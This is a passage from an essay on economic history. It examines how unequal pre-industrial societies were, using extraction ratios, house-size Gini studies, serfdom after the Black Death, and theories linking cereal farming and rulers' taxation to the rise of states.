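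Only figures for how income was divided can show whether an elite took the surplus. Persson cites estimates that put average income in the Roman Empire at two to five times Maddison's 400-dollar minimum, and in England in 1688 at about three and a half times. If those figures are right, between half and four-fifths of Roman income was above the minimum, as was about 70% of English income. An elite could have taken most of that surplus, or many households could have shared it.

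## How unequal incomes and wealth were

Milanovic and colleagues studied who received the surplus in their 28 societies. On average, inequality was about three-quarters as high as it could have been, which suggests that elites usually took a lot of the surplus. But incomes were only slightly more unequal than in modern countries. Both findings can be true because poor societies have a much lower limit on inequality.

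### The highest possible inequality

Let average income be α times subsistence, so that a society with α = 2 produces twice what its members need to survive. Suppose a tiny elite takes the whole surplus. Everyone else gets subsistence, and together they have 1/α of all income. The elite has the rest, 1 − 1/α, or (α − 1)/α.

When a society has only two levels of income, its Gini coefficient equals the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population. A tiny elite makes up almost none of the population, so the highest possible Gini coefficient is (α − 1)/α, which is the surplus as a share of total income. If the elite makes up a larger share ε of the population, the limit is (1 − ε)(α − 1)/α.

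In the earlier example of one rich man among 100 people, ε is 0.01, and the formula again gives limits of 0.047 (0.99 × 0.05/1.05) when α is 1.05 and 0.495 (0.99 × 0.5) when α is 2. As average income grows, the limit rises quickly at first and then flattens out. For a tiny elite, it is 0.67 when average income is three times subsistence, 0.8 at five times and above 0.98 at sixty times, which is roughly the average income of rich countries now.

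The extraction ratio is the actual Gini coefficient divided by this limit. If a tiny elite took three-quarters of the surplus and everyone else shared the rest equally, the ratio would be 75%. In real societies, merchants, officials and richer farmers also lived above subsistence, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the share of the surplus that went to the very top.

### Results for the 28 societies

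| Society | Gini coefficient | Highest possible | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 CE | 0.39 | 0.53 | 75% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 69% |
| Holland, 1561 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 76% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 57% |
| Holland, 1732 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 113% |
| England and Wales, 1759 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 55% |
| England and Wales, 1801 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 61% |
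| Netherlands, 1808 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 68% |
| United Kingdom, 1999 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 38% |
| United States, 2000 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 40% |
| Brazil, 2002 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 63% |

The 28 old societies have an average Gini coefficient of 0.457. Modern countries on roughly the same territories average 0.411, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The coefficients vary much more within each group, from 0.245 in China in 1880 to 0.637 in Chile in 1861 among the old societies, and from 0.26 in Japan to 0.59 in Brazil among the modern ones. The average extraction ratios differ much more between the two groups, at 77% for the old societies and 44% for the modern ones.

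Inequality was as high as it could possibly have been in only a few of the 28 pre-industrial societies in the sample, although Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies?* concludes that this was true of many. Seven had inequality above 90% of the maximum possible, and six of them were under foreign rule, if we count Mughal India as a colony, as Milanovic and colleagues do. Inequality averaged 90% of the maximum in the nine colonies and 71% in the other 19 societies. Colonial rule therefore explains most of the extreme cases, but inequality relative to its maximum was also well above the modern average in societies that governed themselves.

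A ratio above 100%, like Mughal India's, implies that some people lived below subsistence. Milanovic and colleagues suggest that the estimates could be wrong, or that some people in notoriously exploitative places really were dying of hunger and overwork.

### The same Gini coefficient in a poor and a rich society

Rome in 14 CE and the United States in 2000 had almost the same Gini coefficient, but Rome's extraction ratio was nearly twice as high. The difference matters because the same Gini coefficient can leave ordinary people much closer to subsistence in a poor society than in a rich one. Suppose that in two societies a tiny elite takes 40% of all income and everyone else shares the rest equally, so both have a Gini coefficient of 0.4. If average income is 2.1 times subsistence, as in Rome, ordinary people have about 1.3 times subsistence. If average income is 70 times subsistence, they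 have 42 times.

A landlord who took another quarter of a family's income in the poor society would push it below subsistence, while a family in the rich society could lose nine-tenths of its income and still have four times what it needed to survive. Families in the poor society have so little to spare that they can hardly refuse work, move away or take a landlord to court. The extraction ratio is therefore the better guide to how vulnerable ordinary people were, and so to how much power richer people could have over them.

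But the extraction ratio falls whenever average income rises, even if the elite keeps the same share of all income. With a Gini coefficient of 0.4, the ratio is 80% when average income is twice subsistence and 53% when it is four times subsistence. Rising income had this effect in England between 1290 and 1759, when the extraction ratio fell from 69% to 55% even though the Gini coefficient rose from 0.37 to 0.46. Growth also explains most of the difference between past and present extraction ratios. If the modern countries still had the old average Gini coefficient of 0.457, their extraction ratio would be about 49%, close to the actual 44%.

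The elite's share of total income is a more relevant measure of their power to hire other people. A group that receives a fifth of all income can buy about a fifth of what the society produces, including the work of guards and lawyers, whether the society is rich or poor. By this measure, the rich have lost much less power since Roman times than the extraction ratio suggests.

### How reliable the social tables are

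Social tables ignore differences within a class, so Milanovic and colleagues calculated each Gini coefficient twice to see how much this matters. First they assumed no inequality within classes, and then they assumed as much as possible without letting anyone in a lower class earn more than anyone in a higher one. The second method usually changes the coefficient little, raising Rome's, for example, from 0.364 to 0.394. But it raises Mughal India's from 0.385 to 0.489, and its extraction ratio from 89% to 113%. The most extreme result in the study therefore depends on a guess about inequality within classes. Neither method allows for overlap between classes, such as a peasant who was richer than a poor noble.

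The assumed subsistence level has a larger effect. Raising it from 300 to 400 dollars a year increases Rome's extraction ratio from 75% to 107% and China's in 1880 from 55% to 95%. Lowering it to 200 dollars reduces Rome's to 58%. Modern Britain's ratio stays at about 38% at all three levels because British incomes are so far above subsistence. Rome's ratio was clearly higher than modern Britain's, but the estimates are too uncertain to say whether it was higher than Holland's.

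Two other problems affect the comparison with modern countries. The modern figures come from household surveys, which tend to miss the very rich, so modern inequality is probably somewhat higher than they show. On the other hand, each figure covers only a single year, and Milanovic and colleagues think the gap in lifetime incomes was larger in the past, because differences in health and life expectancy between classes have since shrunk enormously.

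### The richest 1% in three empires

Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel, in *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, built a separate social table for each region of the two empires and compared the results with an earlier estimate for the Aztec Empire. The last column of the table below is calculated from the average annual incomes they use, which are $900 for Rome, $750 for the Han and $690 for the Aztecs.

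| Empire | Share of the top 1% | Share of the bottom half | Average income in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, about 165 CE | 19% | 25% | $450 |
| Han China, about 2 CE | 26% | 24% | $360 |
| Aztec Empire, about 1492 | 42% | 23% | $317 |

The poorer half of the population received nearly the same share of income in all three empires, but the Aztec poor had barely more than the 300 dollars people needed to live. The Aztec figures are the least certain because fewer written records survive.

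Big Think reports Gini coefficients of 0.46 for Rome and 0.48 for Han China from this study. At a subsistence income of 300 dollars, these imply extraction ratios of about 69% and 80%. Rome's Gini coefficient is higher than in the study of 28 societies, but its extraction ratio is lower because the assumed average income is over 40% higher in the newer study. The two estimates are for dates 150 years apart, but the difference probably comes more from the assumptions than from any change in Rome.

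The Han empire was more unequal than the Roman Empire, even though the Han taxed land at the same rate everywhere while the Romans exempted Italy from the land tax. Alfani and colleagues attribute this to how each empire treated its provinces. Rome worked with provincial elites and paid almost 400,000 soldiers, many of whom it stationed in poorer frontier regions. The Han distrusted local elites and at least six times forced wealthy families to move to the capital region, where most high officials also lived. Average income there was 3.2 times subsistence, compared with about twice subsistence in the next richest regions.

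These resettlements also show why income shouldn't be treated as a measure of power. The families the Han moved were among the richest in the empire, but they couldn't refuse to leave their homes. Their wealth gave them power over tenants and servants but very little against the emperor.

The share of the top 1% in Rome is close to some estimates for the United States today. The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1% of Americans receive about a fifth of income before tax. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who use different methods to count income missing from tax returns, estimate about 14%. By Piketty, Saez and Zucman's estimates, the poorer half of Americans receives about 13% of income before tax, roughly half the share of the poorer half of Romans. With 13% of Roman income, the poorer half of Romans would have had about 234 dollars a year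 each, which is too little to live on, so their larger share doesn't mean that Rome treated its poor better.

### Who owned the wealth

Wealth is usually more unequal than income. In a farming society, it may be a better guide to power, because landowners could often decide who farmed their land. Guido Alfani's *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Times* (2021) estimates wealth shares in Europe from about 1300, mainly from property tax records, many of them Italian. Just before the Black Death, the richest 10% owned roughly two-thirds of all wealth. Their share fell to about half over the following century, then rose for more than three hundred years, reaching three-quarters or more by 1800.

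Workers' wages rose after the plague, and some used the money to buy land that had come onto the market. Heirs also divided many large estates. The later rise in inequality is harder to explain, because it occurred in stagnant regions as well as growing ones. Alfani attributes much of it to the taxes that states raised for their wars, which took a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. If he is right, political power helped concentrate wealth, since rulers decided whom to tax and whom to exempt.

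The tax officials mostly recorded land and buildings. They often left out people who owned nothing, as well as nobles and clergy who didn't pay the tax. Leaving out both groups probably makes the old inequality figures too low.

The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 10% of American households now own about two-thirds of household wealth, and the richest 1% a little under a third. In Europe, the richest 10% own nearly 60%, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*. These figures include shares and pensions as well as land, so they aren't strictly comparable with the medieval ones. Still, wealth in the United States today seems about as concentrated as it was in Europe before the Black Death. Far more people have political rights now, so either wealth gives its owners less power than it did or the spread of those rights has changed less than it seems to have.

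### House sizes before and after the start of farming

For times and places without tax lists, the Global Dynamics of Inequality project collected measurements of 47,019 houses, mostly in Europe, Asia and the Americas. In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) used these measurements to find out when inequality rose. Because farming began at different times in different places, they dated each settlement by the number of years before or after farming became common in its area.

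| Time since farming became common | Settlements | Average Gini coefficient of house sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

House sizes were hardly more unequal in the first 1,500 years of farming than they had been before it. In small settlements outside larger networks, the Gini coefficient for house size stayed at about 0.25 for thousands of years. Nearly all the increase in inequality came in networks where a large centre ranked above smaller towns and villages. The Gini was typically about 0.10 higher in the centres than in the villages.

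This is direct evidence about farming villages before the first states, for which Karnofsky had only an analogy. It suggests that farming alone didn't make a few families much richer than their neighbours. But different regions dominate different rows of the table. British settlements, mostly from the Roman period, make up 157 of the 241 in the fourth row, and the last row has no settlements from the Americas. Some of the apparent rise over time may therefore come from differences between regions.

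Kohler and colleagues think that inequality grew once land became scarcer than labour, and that larger centres broke up the face-to-face communities whose customs had kept neighbours fairly equal. Better technology didn't always favour the rich. Inequality tended to be higher where people rode horses but lower where they smelted iron, perhaps because iron helped poorer people produce more.

They also dispute Milanovic's claim that inequality had no relationship with average income before the Industrial Revolution. They find that houses in most regions became both larger and more unequal over thousands of years. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* (Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) looks at shorter periods in the same data and finds a much weaker link. Average house size, its measure of productivity, explained 13% of the variation in inequality,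 and a settlement's population explained 6%. When houses in a region grew, inequality was as likely to fall as to rise. In Archaic Greece, for example, houses became both larger and more equal. Growth seems to have allowed high inequality without always leading to it.

### Hierarchy, government and house sizes

If large states had always concentrated wealth, house sizes should have become much more unequal as states added layers of towns and officials. *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (Feinman, Quequezana and Green, 2025) tested this with a slightly different count of 1,176 settlements from the same database. It compared how unequal house sizes were in each settlement with the number of levels in its state's hierarchy, which ranged from one, where all settlements had equal rank, to six in Roman England.

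The number of levels explained only 16% of the variation in inequality (r² = 0.16). This somewhat understates the link, because small samples of houses give unreliable results and villages don't show the full range of wealth in their state. Among settlements with at least 50 measured houses, the figure was 27%. The most unequal settlements were in states with three or more levels, but some settlements in those states were quite equal.

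Government explained part of the difference. Experts on each region scored how autocratic or collective its governments were. When Feinman and colleagues added the autocracy score to the number of levels, the combined score explained 42% of the variation among settlements with at least 50 houses and 50% among those with at least 100. Capitals with extremely unequal houses included Babylon, Assur and Knossos. Athens, Teotihuacan and Mohenjo-daro had more equal houses and collective governments.

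But the experts used architecture as one of three criteria for judging how a city was governed. A palace could therefore make a city look both autocratic and unequal, which would create a link between autocracy and inequality even without other evidence about who ruled.

The experts scored the government of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as collective, but its houses were unusually unequal for a collectively governed capital, and the Aztec Empire had the highest top income share of the three empires above. Nobles may have shared power among themselves while living off tribute from conquered provinces. It is also possible that either the score or the income estimate is wrong. Either way, a capital's score doesn't measure how its rulers treated people elsewhere.

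Counting settlements is misleading here too. The experts scored the governments of 643 settlements that were at the top of their own hierarchy, and rated 563 of them as collective. Only 29 of those 563 had at least two levels of settlement below them. The rest were mostly villages and small towns, so the count is weak evidence of how most people in large states lived.

In the same data, inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended but rose in central Mexico after Teotihuacan declined around 600 CE. When a state collapsed, its rich families didn't always disappear, and new ones could take advantage of the state's absence.

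### What house sizes leave out

Ortman and colleagues argue that house size was a reasonable measure of income before industrialisation but only a minimum measure of wealth. One reason is that larger houses had proportionally less storage space, apparently because rich families turned extra grain into coins, valuables or favours owed to them, which take up little room. A family could also own dozens of houses but live in only one, and archaeologists usually can't tell owners from tenants.

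House sizes can understate how unequally control over land was distributed. If ten families rent identical cottages and fields from a landlord in a distant town who takes half their harvest, house sizes in the village have a Gini coefficient of zero, the same as if the families owned their land and paid nobody. Measuring houses in the town as well would include the landlord's mansion. But a landlord who owned a hundred such villages wouldn't need a house a hundred times as large, so its size would still understate his control over other people's land.

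Another difficulty is that many servants and slaves lived in their masters' houses, where archaeologists count them as members of a large and apparently prosperous household. Adding twenty slaves to a mansion could make the household look richer without making the slaves any better off. Kohler and colleagues tried to record slavery in their database, but the evidence was too patchy to use.

House sizes therefore probably miss a good deal of economic power. They are most useful for showing change over time, and the slow rise in house-size inequality after farming began would be hard to explain if nothing had changed. Low inequality in a single village is much weaker evidence that the villagers had no landlords.

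### When income is a poor guide to power

Even perfect income figures would not show where the money came from. A landlord's rents come from his power over the people who need his land, so a large income from rent is fairly good evidence of power. But a merchant may get rich by selling to strangers abroad and have little authority over his neighbours. Holland in 1732 had an extraction ratio of 72%, nearly the same as Rome's. Yet Rome had millions of slaves, while Holland had no serfs, many of its rich were merchants, and a labourer could leave for another town.

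Income tables can hide slavery even when they include slaves. Alfani and colleagues don't treat Roman slaves as a separate class because slaves' incomes varied so much. They expect most slaves to fall into the two lowest classes, along with most free peasants. Such a table doesn't distinguish a poor man who could leave his farm from one whose owner could sell him.

The extraction ratio can also be higher where people have more say over who governs them. It was 55% in England and Wales in 1759, when only a few per cent of the population could vote, and 63% in Brazil in 2002, when nearly all adults could.

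The Soviet Union is the clearest case of power without great differences in income. Most estimates put its Gini coefficient in the 1980s below 0.3, lower than in the United States and many other capitalist countries. Income figures mostly missed senior officials' better flats, cars and special shops, but even counting these would not measure the officials' power to decide where people worked, what newspapers printed and who could travel abroad. An official who lost his post usually lost that power too.

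## Why farm workers were needed and still had little power

In most societies before 1800, at least two-thirds of the people worked the land. Landlords, priests and soldiers lived on what these workers grew, and would have gone hungry within a year or two if they had stopped farming. Yet farm workers seldom governed anything larger than a village. Places like Athens, where small farmers voted on war and taxes, were rare.

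Farm workers had little power partly because a lord needed workers in general but rarely needed a particular one. If a peasant refused to work, the lord could give the field to a neighbour. This was harder when workers were scarce, and scarcity sometimes made them more powerful. At other times, lords responded to it by taking away the workers' right to leave.

### How many people were slaves or serfs

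According to *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011), employers got most of their labour by force or the threat of it for most of human history. This claim covers only people who worked for someone else. Many peasants worked for their own families on land they owned or rented, so it doesn't follow that most people were slaves or serfs.

The table gives rough estimates for three societies known for coerced labour, meaning work people do under threat of force or without the right to leave.

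| Society | Estimated share of the population | People included |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Italy, around the reign of Augustus | 17–40% | Slaves |
| Korea, seventeenth century | 30–40% | *Nobi*, who belonged to an owner by birth |
| Russian Empire, 1857 | About a third | Serfs of private landlords |

The Roman figure is the least certain, because no count of slaves survives. The historian Peter Brunt estimated that 3 million of Italy's 7.5 million people were slaves, and Keith Hopkins estimated 2 million of 6 million. Walter Scheidel thinks there were only 1 to 1.5 million slaves, many of them in towns. The Korean estimate relies on household registers that survive for only a few districts, and some of these registers list more than half the people as *nobi*. Many *nobi* farmed their own plots and paid their owner a yearly tribute, so historians disagree about whether to call them slaves or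 serfs.

The Russian number is much more reliable because officials counted serfs for tax purposes. They found about 23 million in a population of about 67 million. But the empire also had around 20 million state peasants, who paid dues to the government and needed permission to move away. Counting them as unfree would raise the unfree share of the population from about a third to nearly two-thirds.

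Most societies probably had a smaller share of slaves and serfs than these three. Even in Italy, most people were free by every estimate, and free farmers also had little say under the emperors. So force can't fully explain why farm workers had little power.

### Why landowners bound scarce workers

Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar attributes this change to a shortage of workers.

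Suppose a peasant family can grow 30 sacks of grain a year on unused land and needs 10 to live. To hire the family, a landowner has to offer at least 30, or it will farm for itself. But the family produces only 30 on his land too, so he gains nothing by hiring it. Even if the government gave all the land to landowners, they would compete for the few available workers and bid wages up to nearly 30. A landowner can pay 10 and keep 20 only if the law also forbids the family to leave.

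Domar concludes that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three. The northern colonies of British America had free land and free farmers, but few people there could live off rents. Russia after 1650 had free land and idle landowners, who lived off serfs. In a crowded country, landowners don't need serfs, because free peasants with nowhere else to go will pay high rents.

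Between 1492 and 1595, Russia spent 50 years at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden. The government couldn't raise enough tax to pay its cavalrymen, so it gave them estates. Meanwhile, peasants were leaving the centre of the country for better soil along the Volga, which Russia began to conquer in 1552. The greatest nobles lured others away with privileges and protection. The cavalrymen pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. Some peasant communities wanted this too, because those who stayed had to pay the taxes of those who left.

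The argument also suggests when owners would free their workers. Domar assumes that a free worker produces more than a slave but costs more, and that an owner will free his slaves only if the extra output exceeds the extra cost:

P<sub>f</sub> − P<sub>s</sub> > W<sub>f</sub> − W<sub>s</sub>

Here P<sub>f</sub> and P<sub>s</sub> are the outputs of a free worker and a slave, W<sub>f</sub> is the free worker's wage, and W<sub>s</sub> is the cost of keeping the slave alive. If a free worker grows 30 sacks and earns 28, while a slave grows 24 and eats 10, the owner would gain 6 sacks of output by freeing the slave but pay 18 more in wages. In a crowded country, wages might fall to 11 sacks. The free worker would then cost only one sack more than the slave, so the owner would prefer him even if he grew only two sacks more. Domar writes that slaves in such a country "become free provided they stay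 poor".

Farm workers could therefore be weak even when they were scarce, because scarcity gave landowners a strong reason to bind them. When workers were plentiful, landowners could easily replace them.

But Domar admits that free land is neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom. Serfdom can outlast the labor shortage that led to it, and the American North never relied on slaves for most of its farming. His model explains why landowners wanted serfs, but it takes the government's decision to bind workers as given. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, Conning turns Domar's idea into a formal model and also considers who held rights to land at the start. If a few families own all the good land, peasants may have nowhere to go even in a thinly populated country.

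### When scarcity helps workers

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a scarcity of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer offers a worker a job and also spends money on what they call "guns", which include weapons, guards, friendly courts and anything else that lets the employer harm a worker who refuses. The worker compares the offer with what he could get elsewhere, minus the harm the employer can do to him if he leaves. The more the employer spends on guns, the worse an offer the worker will accept.

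In this model, a scarcity of workers affects coercion in two opposing ways. Fewer workers produce less in total, so each sack of grain sells for more. That makes a worker's effort more valuable and gives his employer a stronger reason to coerce him, as Domar argued. But other employers, or towns, will also pay more for a worker who gets away, so he has less reason to accept a bad offer and is harder to force into one.

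How much an employer coerces a worker depends on the gap between the value of the worker's output and what he could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker produces grain worth 30 coins and could earn 20 elsewhere, a gap of 10. If a plague raises these figures to 36 and 32, the gap falls to 4 and the employer coerces him less. If it raises them to 40 and 22 instead, the gap grows to 18 and the employer coerces him more.

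A worker who runs away may also end up with another coercive employer. That possibility makes leaving less worthwhile, so coercion on one estate makes coercion easier on all the others.

Some evidence for the first effect comes from industrial Britain. Workers there had wages and contracts, but employers used the courts to hold on to them by prosecuting those who left before their contracts ended. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that prosecutions rose when demand for labour rose.

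### Two outcomes of the Black Death

The Black Death of 1347–51 is the best-known test of these ideas. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people but left the fields and tools intact. England's population fell from about 4.8 million just before the plague to about 2.5 million in 1377.

English wages rose a great deal after the plague. The economists Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins found that building craftsmen in southern England earned about 3 pence a day in the 1340s, 5 pence by the 1360s and 6 pence from about 1412. Labourers' pay rose even faster, from about half the craftsmen's rate to two-thirds. High food prices took up much of the increase until the mid-1370s. By the middle of the fifteenth century, a day's wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague.

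English landowners tried to prevent this. Laws of 1349 and 1351 ordered workers to accept the old wages, and lords demanded much higher fees from serfs who wanted to leave. In 1381 rebels entered London and called for an end to serfdom. Richard II promised to end it, then went back on his promise. But serfs kept leaving, and by 1500 few were left in England.

In the east, the outcome was nearly the opposite. The peasants of Brandenburg, Pomerania, Prussia and Poland had been among the freest in Europe. Their population also fell from the late fourteenth century, but over the next two centuries their lords took away their right to leave and made them work more on the lords' own fields.

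Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that labour scarcity in western Europe mostly improved what workers could get elsewhere. They argue that towns in the east were few and weak, so runaways had worse prospects, while western demand for grain made farm labour more valuable. They call this plausible but don't test it with data on prices or wages.

The timing fits only part of their explanation. In his 1976 essay *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, the historian Robert Brenner points out that lords in the east began to tighten serfdom while trade was stagnant. Grain exports may help explain why they tightened it further in the sixteenth century, but not why they started.

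Brenner also doubts that towns determined whether serfs gained their freedom. In most of Europe, less than a tenth of the population lived in towns, and few runaway serfs had the money or skills to become craftsmen. Townspeople often didn't want them. The large towns of Brandenburg, Pomerania and Prussia apparently raised no objection when nobles asked them to make laws against fleeing serfs.

But a serf could leave for another estate instead of a town. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes an older argument, by the historian Michael Postan and others, that the plague left many farms empty and so gave peasants other places to go. An English serf could take over a dead man's farm if its lord was desperate for tenants. That is a good reply to Brenner's point about towns, but the east had empty farms too, and empty land helped peasants only where a lord would take them in and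 nobody could send them back.

### Lords against villages

After the plague, the shortage of workers gave peasants a reason to demand freedom and lords a reason to deny it, so scarcity alone couldn't determine whether peasants became free. Brenner thinks the outcome of their struggle depended on the relative strength of the two sides, and that western peasants did better because their villages were better organised.

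In western Germany, villagers had to manage shared pastures and agree on when to plant, and they often had to defend their grazing rights against the lord. Many villages went on to fix rents, elect their own magistrates or even choose their priest, and made the lords confirm these rights in written charters. Many villages had two or more lords, which gave the peasants more freedom to act.

Lords had organised much of the settlement east of the river Elbe. Villages there were smaller, usually had a single lord and generally had no common land. The head of the village was often the lord's representative. When peasants rose across much of Germany in 1525, East Prussia was the only part of the east to join them. The revolt there centred on a densely populated district whose old peasant communities had survived the German settlement.

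Catalonia is one of Brenner's best cases. After the plague, landowners there used the regional parliament to restrict peasants' movement, and for decades they seemed likely to succeed. The peasants raised armies and fought several wars, with little help from the towns. In 1486 they won their personal freedom and permanent rights to their farms in return for fixed payments.

Fixed payments helped peasants because they limited what a lord could gain from scarcity or crowding. Postan estimated that lords took about half of what unfree peasants produced, partly through fees and labour that they could increase. Free tenants usually owed a set rent. Battle Abbey, in southern England, tried for years to reduce some free tenants to serfs so that it could charge them more, but it failed and had to buy their land. Peasants around Paris also won fixed rents in the thirteenth century, although the region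 was the most crowded in France and landlords could easily have replaced them.

One objection is that Brenner knew much less about the east than about England and France. *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Bohemia* (2009) says that nearly everyone who joined the debate over his essay made only general assertions about central and eastern Europe. The exception was the historian Heide Wunder, who argued that villages east of the Elbe had stronger communal institutions than Brenner believed. If she is right, his main comparison is much weaker.

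There must also be evidence that peasants were strong besides the fact that they won. The German charters help because many are older than the conflicts they are supposed to explain. But most large peasant revolts failed, in both west and east, so Brenner relies on slow resistance in thousands of villages, which is much harder to measure.

Divisions among landowners may have mattered as much as peasant organisation. Domar suggests that English lords who had lost many tenants wanted peasants to be free to move, while those who had lost few wanted to stop them from moving. In Russia, the great nobles favoured free movement because they could outbid smaller landowners for workers. But these nobles lost much of their power under Ivan the Terrible and in the civil wars after 1598, so peasants lost their most useful allies.

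A scarcity of workers still mattered where lords already had the power to coerce. The economic historians Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie compared more than 11,000 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that lords demanded more forced labour where workers were scarcer relative to land. The villages all had the same laws, so the comparison can't show why Bohemia had serfdom at all. The finding fits a combination of Domar's and Brenner's arguments, in which political strength decides whether lords can bind their workers and scarcity affects how much they use that power.

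### Crops that rulers could seize

Even free farmers had little leverage if a ruler could take their harvest. This was much easier with grain than with roots such as cassava, as Scott argued about South-East Asia. Farmers have to store grain for the rest of the year, so a tax collector can seize it long after the harvest. Cassava rots soon after harvest and is about 70% water, which makes it expensive to carry to a distant capital.

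The economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* (2021) that this difference explains where states arose. They argue that an elite can create a surplus by seizing grain, whereas the usual theory is that farming produced the surplus first and this allowed an elite to live without farming. In the earlier example, lords who seized grain left fewer peasants, who each produced more. High yields alone would only have led to more farmers.

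They first tested this on the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a data set on more than 1,200 societies, most described in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It ranks political hierarchy on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that relied mainly on cereals ranked 0.7 levels higher on average than the others.

That could be because states made people grow cereals. To address this, Mayshar and colleagues used climate data to calculate how many more calories cereals could yield than roots and tubers in each place, without irrigation or modern inputs. Rulers couldn't change the climate, so they are less likely to have caused differences in hierarchy that follow these potential yields. Using this method, they estimated that growing cereals raised hierarchy by about 1.2 levels, roughly the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom. Land productivity had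 no clear effect once they accounted for cereals.

For some tests of a much earlier period, they divided the world's land into squares and looked for cities founded before 400 CE in Europe, Asia and Africa. In places that had wild relatives of cereals but none of roots or tubers, 21% of the squares had an ancient city, compared with 1.3% elsewhere. Fertile land with good alternatives to cereals was much less likely to have an ancient city.

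The exchange of crops after Columbus is the most persuasive test, because it changed what people could grow in places whose climate and location stayed the same. Africa and Europe gained maize, but also potatoes and cassava, while the Americas gained wheat and rice. Across 151 modern countries, Mayshar and colleagues found that hierarchy grew more where the exchange gave cereals a larger advantage. Colonisation happened at the same time and could account for some of this. When they excluded the periods in which countries were colonies, the effect shrank by about a third.

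The results from the *Ethnographic Atlas* are less secure. Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main results in a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, but found that they often weakened under other reasonable choices in the analysis. For instance, the main estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant when they limited the influence of the 3% of societies where cereals had the greatest advantage. In one version with extra controls for climate, productive land predicted hierarchy but cereals didn't. They didn't re-examine the tests on ancient cities or the exchange of crops.

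It is also unclear whether taxation explains the link. Mayshar and colleagues had data on the tax burden for only 56 societies, and they accept that cereals could have encouraged hierarchy through trade or shared granaries. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (Sestito, 2022), a preliminary study, finds that states were less likely to form where growing seasons differed from place to place. This fits the idea that rulers preferred a harvest they could collect all at once, but different seasons could also have made it harder to coordinate work or war.

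If the theory is right, farmers' power could depend more on what they grew than on how much. Villagers who could leave their food in the ground had a way to refuse a ruler that villagers with full granaries did not. But farmers with full granaries also had more to fear from bandits. In Mayshar and colleagues' model, farmers are better off under a self-interested elite that drives bandits away than with no state at all.

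### When being needed gave workers leverage

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker who gets better at his present job ends up worse off, because his employer has more to gain from coercing him. A skill that other employers also want protects him by improving his alternatives. Coerced workers therefore have a reason to hide how much they can produce and to learn things that would help them elsewhere. This may be one reason slavery was more common in hard, simple work than in work that required care.

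Being needed gives workers leverage only if they can leave, organise or withhold something their rulers want. After the English revolt of 1381 failed, serfs could still move to other estates. Catalan peasants faced laws against moving but won by organising. Hill farmers in South-East Asia who grew root crops could keep food from tax collectors even without a strong village government.

Rulers could block peasants' attempts to leave, organise or withhold work. Laws against runaways made leaving dangerous, and a single lord could stop a village from organising more easily than several competing lords could. Withholding work was risky because peasants who let the harvest rot lost their own food too, while the lord might have grain in store. They had a better chance if they kept working their own fields and refused only the labour they owed on the lord's.

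Automation could take away workers' leverage by making them unnecessary, but workers have also lost leverage when employers badly needed them. Russian peasants became serfs just when landowners were competing hardest for their labour.

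## Whether rulers depended on the people who fought for them

Farm workers could seldom win concessions by refusing to farm, but in some societies many of them also fought in wars. A ruler who relied on thousands of armed farmers had a reason to keep them content, and couldn't easily crush them if he failed. Some social scientists think this explains why ordinary people had a say in some societies but not in others.

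### Why a ruler might limit himself

A ruler may leave farmers part of their harvest even if nobody can force him to. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson compares rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. People who expect this have little reason to grow or build anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect every year, so he gains more by taking only part of the harvest. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who fought a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

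Suppose the farmers in a district would grow 100 sacks of grain if they paid no tax, and one sack fewer for each percentage point of tax. Suppose also that the ruler needs more guards and collectors as the tax rises.

| Tax rate | Harvest | Tax collected | Guards and collectors | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
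| 60% | 40 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Olson's ruler picks the tax rate that raises the most revenue, which is 50% here. Olson says little about the cost of policing, but a ruler who counted it would stop at 40%. High taxes here make the same farmers produce less, whereas high rents in the earlier example of lords and peasants reduced the number of peasants.

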